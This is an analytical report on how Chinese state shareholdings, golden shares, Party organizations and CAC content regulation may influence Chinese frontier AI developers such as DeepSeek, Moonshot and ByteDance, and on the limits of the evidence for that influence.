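# How party-state ownership and control shape the safety and behavior of Chinese frontier AI models

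## The companies, the party-state and the three channels of influence

Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems that are among the most capable at a given time. American companies build the strongest ones, and Chinese companies build most of the others. Many of the Chinese developers look like ordinary technology businesses, run by their founders and funded by venture capital, but the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs can influence them in three ways. State bodies hold shares in some of the companies, and the Party has organizations among their employees. Regulators also set conditions on a model's output that a company must meet before offering the model to the Chinese public.

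The consequences extend beyond China because several of these companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reported that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of such models, between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, adaptations of Chinese models made up 63% of new adapted models on Hugging Face. A programmer in Brazil who builds on one of these models avoids any filter that the Chinese company runs on its own website, but she still gets the behavior that the company trained into the model unless she trains it out.

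### The companies and their models

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), an ownership study based on Chinese corporate filings, covers five independent developers that have pulled ahead of the rest. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund whose owner, Liang Wenfeng, founded the lab in 2023 and paid for it himself. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI in Beijing the same year and holds just over half of its Beijing company. StepFun, in Shanghai, is led by its chief executive, Jiang Daxin, who once worked at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. Yan Junjie runs MiniMax, also in Shanghai. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, came out of Tsinghua University's computer-science department in 2019. Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong on consecutive days in January 2026, while the other three were still private in August.

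Four much larger internet platforms also build frontier models and invest in their smaller rivals: Alibaba (shopping and cloud computing), Tencent (the messaging app WeChat, and games), ByteDance (TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin) and Baidu (search). WireScreen found that Tencent had invested in all five independents and Alibaba in three. Tencent put about 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first outside funding round, more than any other outside investor, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (刘, 2026).

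Moonshot's leading model is Kimi K3.1 Pro. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, described it as a further-trained version of July's Kimi K3 with 3 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). Moonshot released the weights on November 4. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported that Alibaba kept the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max closed, unlike earlier Qwen flagships. DeepSeek's current model, V4.1 Flash, has 552 billion parameters and open weights. DeepSeek (2026) called it the smallest of a new series in its September announcement and referred to a V4.1 Pro still to come.

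Zhipu has GLM-5.3, Tencent has Hy4, and MiniMax has its M3 line. *中国大模型进化* (吕, 2026) reports that StepFun's chairman, Yin Qi, promised a model named Step 4 for the second half of 2026. ByteDance's models power the chatbot Doubao, and Baidu's are called Ernie.

### How far they trail

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight Chinese model was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that closed models had first reached 93 days earlier with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The leader by December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison covers only public releases, and Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with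 private models.

Other measures mostly give a larger gap. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. An undated forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions but 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private ones. The private benchmarks are probably the fairer test because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, but the analysis may be older than Epoch AI's estimate.

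User votes give a slightly different picture. The website Arena shows people two anonymous answers and asks which they prefer. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's rankings, listed no Chinese model in the overall top twenty in the third week of November. The highest, Kimi K3, ranked 22nd with 1,488 points, against 1,527 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, so voters would prefer Gemini in only roughly 56 of 100 direct comparisons. The gap is larger on Arena's ranking for agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Claude Fable 5.2 led with a net improvement score of 27.44%, while Qwen4-Max, the best Chinese entry, scored 7.3%. Qwen4-Max also finished ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so estimates that count only open-weight models may slightly understate what Chinese companies can do.

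Each of these gaps is too small to make the safety of Chinese models less important. Kimi's score on a cybersecurity skill index cited by Franzen rose from 41% to 64% between K3 and K3.1 Pro, which were released about three months apart.

### The party-state and its bodies

The term "party-state" means the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, treated as one system of authority. The Party appoints senior officials throughout the administration, whereas in most countries a governing party supplies ministers and the administration stays in place when that party loses an election. Party committees also work inside ministries, courts, universities and state companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), for example, is the main government regulator of online content and public AI services and, under a second name, the office of a Party commission that Xi Jinping heads.

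Bodies within one system of authority can still have different aims. The CAC mainly regulates what people can read and say online. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates industry, telecoms and software vulnerabilities, and also wants Chinese industry to grow. State asset administrators, with a central commission in Beijing and local counterparts below it, manage the government's shares in companies. National investment funds include the pension reserve and the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which The Wire China reported in June 2026 was close to investing in DeepSeek. Other funds belong to provinces and cities that want local jobs and tax revenue. A city finance bureau with money in a venture fund may care about the return but not about how a chatbot answers questions on Taiwan.

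### The three channels

State bodies can gain influence over a company by buying shares. A large stake brings votes, while a special management share, or golden share, is a small stake, usually about 1%, that carries rights such as a board seat or a say over content. But much of the state money in the independent developers comes through investment funds, and the public bodies behind those funds may never deal with the company. WireScreen traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, none of which is a direct shareholder. State ownership changes a model only if it leads someone to act. For instance, a state-appointed director might object to a release, or a founder who hopes for more public money might act on what they think officials want.

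The Party can also influence a company from inside through a Party organization, which is a cell, branch or committee that the Party sets up among its members there. The Party's constitution calls for one wherever at least three full members work, regardless of who owns the company or whether its founder is a member. A February 2025 list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI, reproduced by WireScreen, included seven Party members, only one of whom was a chief executive. A Party organization may be a formality, or it could matter through the managers who sit on it, its knowledge of what goes on in the company, or the political training it gives staff.

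Content regulation can influence a company even without state shareholders or party members. Before a company offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public, it must complete a security assessment (a set of tests) and a filing (a registration with the authorities). The CAC can later act against the service if its answers break the rules. Every provider therefore has a commercial reason to shape its model's answers, even if it has no state funding.

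### Ownership, votes and regulatory power

A single percentage cannot show how much of a Chinese AI company the state controls. Consider a hypothetical company, Lantern, with 100 shares. Its founder owns 25 shares that carry ten votes each, while all other shares carry one vote each. A venture fund that got half its money from a city government holds 20 shares. A state fund holds one share, with the right to appoint one director. Private investors own the remaining 54.

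| Holder | Share of ownership | Share of votes | Other power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 25% | 76.9% | Manages the company |
| Venture fund (half city money) | 20% | 6.2% | None |
| State fund | 1% | 0.3% | Appoints one director |
| Private investors | 54% | 16.6% | None |
| CAC | 0% | 0% | Can bar the service from the Chinese public |

Economic ownership is a claim on the company's profits and on its value in a sale. To find the state's portion, called its look-through ownership, an analyst has to trace each fund back to the people and bodies that paid into it. At Lantern the state's portion is 11%, which is half of the venture fund's 20 shares plus the state fund's one share.

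Voting control is the power to decide shareholder votes. Here the founder holds 250 of the 325 votes, enough to win any ordinary shareholder vote. The city has no vote of its own, because the venture fund's manager casts the fund's votes. The state fund's single vote can't change the result of an ordinary vote, but its director gets the same information as the rest of the board.

Regulatory power comes from law. The CAC has no stake in Lantern, but it can stop the founder from offering her model to the Chinese public.

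Ownership and voting power are also separate in real companies. At MiniMax, Yan Junjie's holding vehicles had 72.1% of the votes when the company listed and 22.7% of the shares after it sold new stock in July 2026. At DeepSeek, commercial investors received units without votes under the reported terms of the June funding round, so Tencent's 10 billion yuan would have bought a claim on the company's value but no say in shareholder decisions. Most of WireScreen's percentages are also limited because Chinese filings cover only the operating company on the mainland, and a parent company abroad may have quite different owners.

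### What needs explaining, and why it is hard

Each channel might affect three decisions that developers make. The first is the alignment target, which is the behavior they train a model towards, including what it should refuse and whose values it should follow. An alignment target can include both refusing to help build a bomb and repeating the official position on Taiwan. The second is what to test for. A company can check thousands of answers for forbidden political content without ever running a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The third is whom to tell when something goes wrong. Incident reports go to an authority and may not be disclosed to the public, so a government can know a good deal about failures that users never hear about.

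A model's behavior is hard to trace to its developer's ownership, mainly because the content rules bind every public provider. Suppose a tester asks the models of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax about the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, and all three decline to answer. WireScreen attributes 0.28% of DeepSeek and 18.1% of Moonshot to the state, and gives no state holding for MiniMax. But all three companies serve the Chinese public under the same rules, which would be enough on their own to produce the three refusals. The test would not rule out an effect from state shareholders, because they might be pushing in the same direction as the regulator.

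Comparing one company before and after the state invests looks more promising, because the founder and the rules can stay the same. DeepSeek seems an obvious candidate, since it closed its first outside funding round, which included the national AI fund, in June 2026. But in September it released V4.1 Flash, with a new architecture, a new pretraining method and more reinforcement learning than before. If the new model handled political questions differently from the old one, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the investor or the training was responsible.

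Comparisons between companies are also subject to selection bias. Public funds may prefer developers that already get on well with regulators, in which case compliance would lead to investment rather than result from it. The companies are also not fully separate cases, because Tencent has invested in all five independents. With so few companies, a single unusual founder could create an apparent pattern.

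Decisions that the rules leave to the company would provide better evidence. If the law does not require a developer to publish the results of a dangerous-capability evaluation, a state shareholder could still press it to publish or withhold them, and companies with different owners might behave differently. Records of an actual intervention, such as a director's objection to a release or an instruction from a Party committee, would be even stronger evidence.

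## Golden shares in the internet platforms: what a one percent stake can do

The state fund that owns 1% of Lantern has real counterparts. Between 2020 and 2023, companies linked to the CAC bought 1% stakes in subsidiaries of Weibo (a social media platform similar to X), ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The buyers were mainly concerned with news and video, but ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also build frontier models. Weibo publishes the main terms of its deal, and journalists have seen the charter of ByteDance's subsidiary, but accounts of the Alibaba and Tencent deals give little beyond the buyer and the size of the stake.

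### From state media to private platforms

Governments in many countries, including the United States, have held golden shares. The idea entered Chinese policy in 2013 as a way to reduce state ownership, nearly the opposite of its present purpose. *China's New Way to Control Its Biggest Companies* (Lingling Wei, 2023) reports that, under a reform program Xi Jinping issued that year, the state would sell its majority stakes in media companies to private investors and keep some control through a small special holding. The Party's publicity departments, or their investment units, would still keep controlling stakes in media ventures, according to South China Morning Post's *China eases grip on media industry*.

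Officials later applied the idea to companies that the state had never owned. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups taking these shares to demand at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times article that the NZ Herald carried in January 2023. That advice probably explains why 1% keeps recurring, though companies may have granted less than the regulator advised the groups to demand. Wei reports that from 2016 the authorities also discussed giving online media companies licenses to expand if the companies sold them shares.

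The CAC wrote golden shares into its rules for online news in 2017. Under these rules, a company needs a three-year license to publish news, repost it or run a platform where others post it, and "news" includes commentary on politics, the economy and foreign affairs. In DigiChina's English translation, *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), Article 6 applies the special management share system to providers "meeting conditions" and leaves the details to later rules. The article does not specify the conditions, the size of the stake or the rights that come with it. Sayari's *China’s Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a brief from a corporate-data company, overstates the rules when it describes them as an order to every online news provider.

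Even so, a company that needs a license can hardly refuse. ByteDance told Wei that its main Chinese subsidiary had to adopt a special management share to get the licenses for its apps.

The usual buyer is the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC and the Ministry of Finance set up in 2017, or a company under it. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, wrote in the Oman Observer's *China’s golden tech grab* (2022) that the fund had invested in more than 40 technology companies, including the AI developer SenseTime. Most of these investments did not appear to her to be golden shares, and she could identify a board seat at only two companies, Weibo and ByteDance.

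Chinese company records don't identify golden shares, so outsiders have to infer which stakes qualify. Sayari's analysts look for a holding of about 1%, a buyer with state owners, and a new director with no previous connection to the company. These clues can identify a likely golden share but not the rights attached to it.

### The four stakes

All four buyers have names beginning with "Wangtou", short for "internet investment", and Sayari found some of the same people among their officers.

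| Parent company | Date | Buyer and price of the 1% | Subsidiary | State-linked director | Rights on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | April 2020 | WangTouTongDa, 10.7 million yuan | Beijing Weimeng Technology | Not named in Weibo's annual report | One of three board seats; veto over some content matters and some financings |
| ByteDance | April 2021 | WangTouZhongwen, 2 million yuan | Beijing ByteDance Technology, now Beijing Douyin Information Service | Wu Shugang, later another CAC official | One of three board seats; approval of the editor-in-chief; choice of who chairs a content committee |
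| Alibaba | January 4, 2023 | Wangtou Suicheng, price not reported | Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology | Zhou Mo | Board seat; no others reported |
| Tencent | October 18, 2023 | Wangtou Zhicheng, 600,000 yuan | Shenzhen Yayue Technology | None reported | None reported |

The firmest evidence comes from Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), because a listed company answers to regulators for what it tells investors. Weibo discloses that the buyer can appoint one of Weimeng's three directors and can veto "certain matters related to content decision" and certain future financings of Weimeng. The report does not list the content matters, so the veto might cover only changes to general content policy, or it might extend to decisions about a single post.

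The buyer of the stake in ByteDance's subsidiary represented three state groups, including a fund connected to the CAC. Its director, Wu Shugang, had headed the CAC division that supervises online commentary. According to the charter documents described in the NZ Herald, Wu had a say over the subsidiary's business strategy, investment plans, mergers and use of profits, and a vote on its top three executives and their pay. The other two directors could outvote Wu on some of these issues, but the company needed Wu's approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who acts as chief censor. Wu could also chair a "content safety committee" or choose its chair, and could call a board meeting at any time. Wei reports that by March 2023 an official from the CAC bureau that oversees data security and algorithms had taken the seat.

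People involved in the policy discussions told Wei that the government sought the deal because it wanted a say over TikTok's recommendation algorithm after Donald Trump tried to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. But Ye reported for Reuters in October 2023 that ByteDance had agreed to the stake in late 2019, months before Trump's attempt in the summer of 2020. The dispute may have affected what officials later wanted from the seat, but it can't explain why they asked for one.

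The Alibaba stake is in a company whose businesses include the video site Youku and the browser UCWeb. Two people involved told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted tighter control over content on both. The new director, Zhou Mo, has the same name as a mid-level CAC official, so a connection is likely but unproven. The arm involved brought in only about 4% of Alibaba's revenue, according to Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*. Ye mentions special stakes in two Alibaba units but does not describe the rights attached to them.

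Tencent seems to have cared which part of the state became its shareholder. In January 2023, a person close to the company said it was pushing for a government body from Shenzhen, its home city, to take the stake. That October, the stake went instead to a company belonging to the China Internet Investment Fund. The video company Bilibili also hoped for an investor from Shanghai, where it is based. Perhaps both expected a local government to be an easier partner than the national internet regulator.

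A fifth case shows why it is risky to assume that the terms missing from the table match those of the better-known deals. In 2022 Beijing's city broadcaster took a 1% stake in the main Chinese company of the short-video app Kuaishou. At about the same time, a director with the same name as a former executive at one of the broadcaster's subsidiaries joined the board. But Kuaishou said the broadcaster had no veto over its business, according to a Reuters headline cited by Sayari.

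### How a stake in a subsidiary reaches content

Weibo's structure shows why a buyer interested in content would choose a subsidiary over the listed company. Investors in New York and Hong Kong buy shares in Weibo Corporation, which is registered in the Cayman Islands. China bars foreign-funded companies from providing online news, so Weibo Corporation can't own Weimeng, the business that holds the news license. Four employees of Weibo or its parent, Sina, hold 99% of Weimeng in their own names, and contracts transfer their shareholder power to Weibo.

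Under these contracts, the four employees give all their votes to a Chinese subsidiary that Weibo wholly owns. They also pledge their shares to the subsidiary and give it the right to buy them out at a fixed price. Weimeng pays the subsidiary most of its earnings as service fees. Weibo therefore runs Weimeng and collects its profits without owning any of it. Accountants call a company controlled this way a variable interest entity.

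The contracts don't cover the state's 1%, so Weibo can't vote those shares and has no contractual right to buy them back. Under ordinary majority rule, the other two directors could still outvote the state's director. The state's power comes from their agreement not to act on certain matters without the state shareholder's consent. For example, if Weimeng's board wanted to relax its rules on political commentary, and this counted as one of the protected content matters, the state shareholder could block the change even if the other two directors voted for it. Those two directors could still choose a new office over the state's objection.

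Even with a veto on the board, the staff still make thousands of daily decisions about posts and videos, so the editor-in-chief matters. The CAC's 2017 rules require every online news provider to have an editor-in-chief with overall responsibility for content, and to report the appointment to the authorities. ByteDance's charter also makes the choice depend on the state director. An editor who owes the job partly to that director has a reason to anticipate what the director wants, even if the director never comments on an individual video.

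The state's stake in Weimeng gives it no control of the parent company, Weibo Corporation, and no vote there. Weibo reports that it still controls Weimeng and includes Weimeng's results in its accounts. But Weibo depends on the licensed business, since Weimeng and a sister company with the same kind of contracts brought in 85.9% of its revenue in 2025. A state shareholder with a say over Weimeng's content can influence most of what Chinese users see on Weibo without owning any of the listed company.

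The low prices also suggest that the buyers wanted the rights more than the profits. WangTouZhongwen paid 2 million yuan for its 1 percent stake, which values the whole ByteDance subsidiary at 200 million yuan. That subsidiary held licenses for Douyin and the news app Toutiao. Bloomberg's *Beijing Tightens Grip on ByteDance With Rare China Board Seat* (2021) described ByteDance as the world's largest private technology company.

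ByteDance bases its claim that TikTok is separate on the same structure. Fortune (2023) described a company chart in which contracts connect the Beijing subsidiary to the parent, and ByteDance says the subsidiary owns no part of ByteDance's global operations and has no input into them. So, on paper, the state director has no seat at the company that owns TikTok. Informal pressure could still extend beyond the state's formal rights, because the parent's managers want to keep their Chinese licenses.

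### Doubao and Qwen

The stakes would bear directly on AI models if the subsidiaries with state directors also trained those models or offered them to the public. Neither link is established for Alibaba's Qwen or ByteDance's Doubao. Laura He's CNN analysis, *China still wants to control Big Tech. It's just pulling different strings*, lists UCWeb and Youku among Lujiao's businesses and does not mention Qwen.

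Doubao appears more closely linked to the golden share. KrASIA reported that Douyin Group began external testing of the chatbot in August 2023, and Fortune's chart puts the Beijing subsidiary under a company of that name. But the announcement does not identify which company runs Doubao, and a group can contain many. Tencent's Shenzhen Yayue is even harder to link to an AI model, since Ye describes its business only as information technology and internet services.

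The CAC's public register of generative AI services lists each model's name and the company that filed it, according to DataGuidance's *China* (2024). If Doubao is listed under Beijing Douyin Information Service, then the company answerable for the chatbot has a state shareholder with special rights, though the engineers who train the model might still work for another subsidiary.

Even if there were a match, it would be unclear whether the director's rights cover a chatbot. The reported clauses of ByteDance's charter predate Doubao and concern its media platforms in China, such as Douyin and Toutiao. A content safety committee might treat a chatbot's answers as content or leave them to the team that handles AI filings. The voting stake in DeepSeek avoids this uncertainty because DeepSeek's business is building models.

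### Control from inside, or a substitute for crackdowns

Some analysts see the shares as direct state control. Jamestown Foundation's *TikTok a threat to US national security* (2024) argues that the board seat gives the government direct influence over ByteDance's operations, including the management of TikTok's algorithm. Alex Capri of the Hinrich Foundation told CNN that the aim was surveillance and censorship "from the inside out". The charter partly supports these views, since officials gained power over the subsidiary's chief censor. But the reported rights do not extend to TikTok's algorithm, so that claim depends either on what Wei's sources said about the government's intentions or on the assumption that a director in Beijing can informally influence the whole group.

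In 2022, Zhang saw the shares as a possible substitute for harsher measures. China's crackdown on technology companies had cut their market value by more than $1.5 trillion, and a state director would let officials object before a company acted. Her example was Didi, a ride-hailing company that listed in New York in 2021 after ignoring the CAC's advice to complete a cybersecurity review first. The CAC opened an investigation within days, and Didi eventually left the exchange. Zhang suggested that a state director might have vetoed the listing.

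The Didi example probably overstates the power of a golden share. The listed company was Didi's offshore parent, while the four stakes described here are all in Chinese subsidiaries. The veto over financing that Weibo disclosed applies to its subsidiary Weimeng, and the disclosure does not mention share sales by the parent. A golden share like Weibo's might have given the CAC early warning of Didi's plan to list but no power to stop it.

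Zhang herself doubted that the shares would protect companies from regulators, and Weibo's experience supports her. The CAC fined Weibo 44 times between January and November 2021, a total of just over $2 million, although a CAC-backed shareholder had held its board seat since 2020. In December the CAC fined Weibo again and publicly reprimanded it over content moderation, and Weibo's stock fell almost 10% in a day. The fund's stake in Full Truck Alliance, a truck-hailing company, also did not prevent a surprise cybersecurity review two weeks after the company listed in New York.

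The fines also suggest that a board seat does not give the state close control of content. If the director could have prevented Weibo's failures from inside, the CAC would have had less to punish. Zhang's explanation is that boards consider few of the everyday decisions that regulators care about. On ordinary content, the seat may add little to the CAC's existing powers as regulator. It is probably more useful for getting early information and for influencing decisions that no rule covers, such as ByteDance's investment plans or executive pay.

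Officials' formal rights are also better documented than their use. Weibo confirms the veto in a filing. At ByteDance, the charter establishes the power over the editor-in-chief, but the claim of a general veto over Douyin content comes from people close to the subsidiary who spoke to Wei. A veto at Alibaba's or Tencent's subsidiary is an assumption based on the other two cases. Neither Wei nor Zhang describes a state director blocking a decision. This is only weak evidence that vetoes are rare, because managers who know a director will object may never bring the proposal to a vote.

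### Later developments and effects on the companies

Weibo's arrangement was still in place in April 2026, when the company published its latest annual report. Weimeng obtained a news license in July 2025 that runs until July 2028. China's list of restricted industries, updated in April 2025, bars companies without state capital from gathering or publishing news and from live-streaming political and other sensitive events. Weibo says it only reposts news that others have published and runs a platform for it. It does not argue that a 1% state shareholder makes Weimeng a state-funded company, so the stake doesn't seem to have opened the most restricted activities to Weibo.

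A joint venture now runs TikTok in the United States with a licensed copy of the recommendation algorithm, while ByteDance keeps the underlying intellectual property. Legis1's account of ByteDance after that deal still lists the 1% stake in the Beijing subsidiary and the board seat. Keeping the intellectual property fits the aim that Wei's sources attributed to Beijing, but ByteDance also had commercial reasons to keep its most valuable technology.

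There is little systematic evidence on how companies fare after selling a golden share. In an essay summarized in the Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (2025), the media scholar Angela Xiao Wu argues that platforms gave up some decision-making power to obtain news data they needed for their business, and that the shares ended up limiting their ability to profit from global markets. Consistent with her account, ByteDance tried to distance itself from its own subsidiary in 2022 by removing "ByteDance" from the subsidiary's name, partly to address American concerns about TikTok.

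A statistical study would have trouble even with the dates. The state's stake in ByteDance appeared on the company register about eighteen months after the reported agreement. A researcher who used the registration date would treat those months as free of state influence, although ByteDance's managers already knew that an official would be joining the board. The crackdown on technology companies also began between the agreement and the registration, in late 2020, so a change in ByteDance's behavior around that time could have come from either the stake or the crackdown.

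## State capital in the companies that build frontier models

The state's voting stake in DeepSeek is smaller than the 1% holdings in the platforms, and no one has reported a veto or board seat attached to it. A national fund bought the stake in June 2026, when DeepSeek first took outside money. In October, state-owned companies and their funds invested more than twenty-five times as much as the fund and apparently got no votes.

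### DeepSeek's two rounds

The largest backer of DeepSeek's June round was its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Tencent added 10 billion and companies tied to the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund supplied only about 980 million of the 51 billion yuan total, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026). In May, before the round closed, Fortune had named a different state fund as lead investor, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, which is the government's main vehicle for backing chipmakers.

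*DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026) describes the unusual terms Liang set. Commercial investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, and the partnership holds the DeepSeek shares. They get priority access to financial information and a first chance to invest in later rounds, but they have no votes and can't sell for five years. Liang's team also insisted on checking who was behind every investing fund. The only exception was the national AI fund, which bought shares in DeepSeek itself, with votes and without the lock-up.

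DeepSeek opened a second funding round in July with a target of 50 billion yuan and closed it in October with about 105.5 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* found some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. By The Information's count, state investors supplied about 27% of the money, compared with 2% in the June round. That works out to about 19% across both rounds.

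| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Reported value after the round | 338 to 400 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' part of the money | 2% | 27% |
| Partnership's share of DeepSeek | 8.52% | 17.27% |
| Votes for investors in the partnership | None | None |
| National AI fund | About 1 billion yuan, direct, with votes | Another 1 billion yuan, probably direct |

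The new state investors don't seem to have received votes. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, reports that investors in the October round put in money without getting votes, as in the June round, this time through a new partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan. The company register is consistent with that account. It lists 31 outside investors as partners and a company 99% owned by Liang as the managing partner. Liang's company holds only 0.0001% of the partnership, but as managing partner it decides how the partnership votes its DeepSeek shares. DeepSeek has not published the terms, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) points out, so the claim that these investors have no votes is based on press reports and the partnership's structure.

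The register can also be used to check the 27%. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) lists the telecoms operator China Mobile and the broker Citic Securities with 7.65% of the partnership each, an affiliate of the insurer China Life with 4.78%, and China Telecom with 2.87%. Two vehicles of the investment bank CICC hold 1.91% between them, and a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC holds 1.60%. Together these state-linked investors hold about 26.5% of the partnership, or 4.6% of DeepSeek. Several also have private shareholders, so the government's effective share is lower.

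The national AI fund is not on the list, although The Information reported that it invested another 1 billion yuan. DeepSeek's registered capital grew by slightly more than the partnership contributed, and the difference equals 0.16% of the company. At October's valuation, a 0.16% stake costs almost exactly 1 billion yuan. The fund therefore probably bought shares directly again, and those shares probably carry votes. October's new shares would have diluted its original 0.28% stake to 0.23%, so it would now hold about 0.39%.

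### Why a small stake with votes differs from a large one without

An investor's percentage stake is the amount it paid divided by the company's value after the round. One billion yuan would buy 0.30% of DeepSeek at the lowest valuation reported in June, 338 billion yuan, and 0.25% at the highest, 400 billion. The fund holds about 0.28%, according to the July register described in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). If the fund paid 980 million yuan, DeepSeek was worth 350 billion. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) calculates a range of valuations with the same upper limit, using disclosures from listed companies with small indirect stakes.

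Tencent has invested 20 billion yuan over the two rounds and owns about 4% of DeepSeek through the partnerships. Its stake is roughly ten times the national fund's, but the fund can vote at shareholder meetings and Tencent can't.

The fund's vote won't change the outcome, though. WireScreen describes the fund's stake as the only outside one with voting rights, which leaves about 99.6% of the votes with Liang's side. Under China's Company Law, shareholders need a tenth of the votes to call a special meeting and more than a third to block a change to the company's charter, and the fund has far less than either.

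The fund does have a shareholder's right to information. Under the same law, any direct shareholder of a limited company can read the minutes of shareholder meetings, the board's resolutions and the financial reports. Investors in the partnership aren't direct shareholders, so they get whatever information Liang agreed to give them. The fund can also sell its stake when it likes, which could embarrass DeepSeek more than any vote.

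There are several possible reasons why the fund got better terms than Tencent while investing a tenth as much. Officials may have wanted a say in the company's decisions. Another possibility is that some state investors can't accept a structure like Liang's. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that at least one state investor stayed out of the October round because its own requirements ruled out entering the partnership. The national fund may have had a similar rule, in which case it got votes because it had to invest outside the partnership. Liang may also have wanted a national fund as a shareholder to signal official approval, since its stake was too small to threaten him.

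### Moonshot and the look-through method

None of the thirteen direct shareholders of Moonshot's Beijing company is a government body, so the state's 18.1% comes entirely from WireScreen's look-through calculation. As at Lantern, WireScreen multiplies the percentages along each chain of owners. For example, an investment partnership that WireScreen calls a growth fund holds 11.8% of Moonshot. If a city had supplied a quarter of the partnership's money, the city's look-through share of Moonshot would be about 3%. When the same body is behind several shareholders, WireScreen adds together its shares from each chain.

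WireScreen attributes 7.4% to the National Council for Social Security Fund, which invests China's pension reserve. Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7%, the central government's state asset administrator 1.3%, the city of Yangzhou 1% and Shanghai's asset administrator 0.8%. Thirteen other offices each have between 0.1% and 0.6%.

These bodies would profit if Moonshot did well, but they probably have little influence over it. The pension reserve may be two or three contracts away from anyone who talks to Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin. The eighteen bodies also have little reason to act together and no obvious way to do so.

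State money is also hard for a Chinese start-up to avoid. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that one data provider tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). Almost any company that raises money from Chinese funds will therefore have government bodies as indirect investors, so the 18.1% is weak evidence that anyone in government chose to back Moonshot.

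Some later investments look more deliberate. In May 2026, *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) reported that China Mobile, the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund and a fund under the state-owned Shanghai Guosheng Group had joined Moonshot's shareholders. This can be consistent with WireScreen's finding that no government body was on the direct register in August, because WireScreen does not count state enterprises (4.5%), guidance funds (3.6%) or state-linked insurers (1.8%) as government bodies. China Mobile would therefore not count as one. WireScreen never adds these categories together, presumably because the same shares could be counted twice, once under a state enterprise and again under the government body that owns it.

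The calculation covers only Moonshot's Beijing company. Press reports put Alibaba's stake in Moonshot between the mid-teens and 36%. A 36% stake could not fit in the Beijing company, because Yang and the two largest funds hold 67.6% of it. If the 36% figure is right, much of Alibaba's stake must be in a parent company abroad, and the state's share of the whole group could be quite different from 18.1%.

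### Zhipu, StepFun and MiniMax

The figures for the other three independents come from different kinds of record, so a ranking by state ownership would be misleading.

| Company | State holding on record | Source and date | Main gap | Founders' position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 4.9%, plus 3.5% for Tsinghua University | Prospectus for the January 2026 listing | Share sales and purchases since then | Eight shareholders acting together, 30.2% |
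| StepFun | No percentage | Older register; a new one was pending in August 2026 | The January 2026 state investors | Register no longer current |
| MiniMax | No figure given | Listed group's records, August 2026 | Small holdings bought on the exchange | 72.1% of votes at listing |

Zhipu's percentages are the most reliable because the company published them itself, but they are becoming outdated. 新京报 reported in July that at least four Beijing state funds back JSC International Investment Fund, a cornerstone investor in Zhipu's Hong Kong listing. The 4.9% may not include their money. Zhipu was also preparing to sell shares worth 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, according to 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026), which would dilute every existing holder's stake.

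State investors, including Shanghai state vehicles, China Life and Pudong Venture Capital, joined StepFun's funding round in January 2026. But WireScreen's register predates the company's conversion to a joint-stock company in April, and shows the chief executive, Jiang Daxin, holding 99%. That figure probably reflects the old structure, in which outside investors held shares in a parent company abroad, and it can't be used to work out the state's current share.

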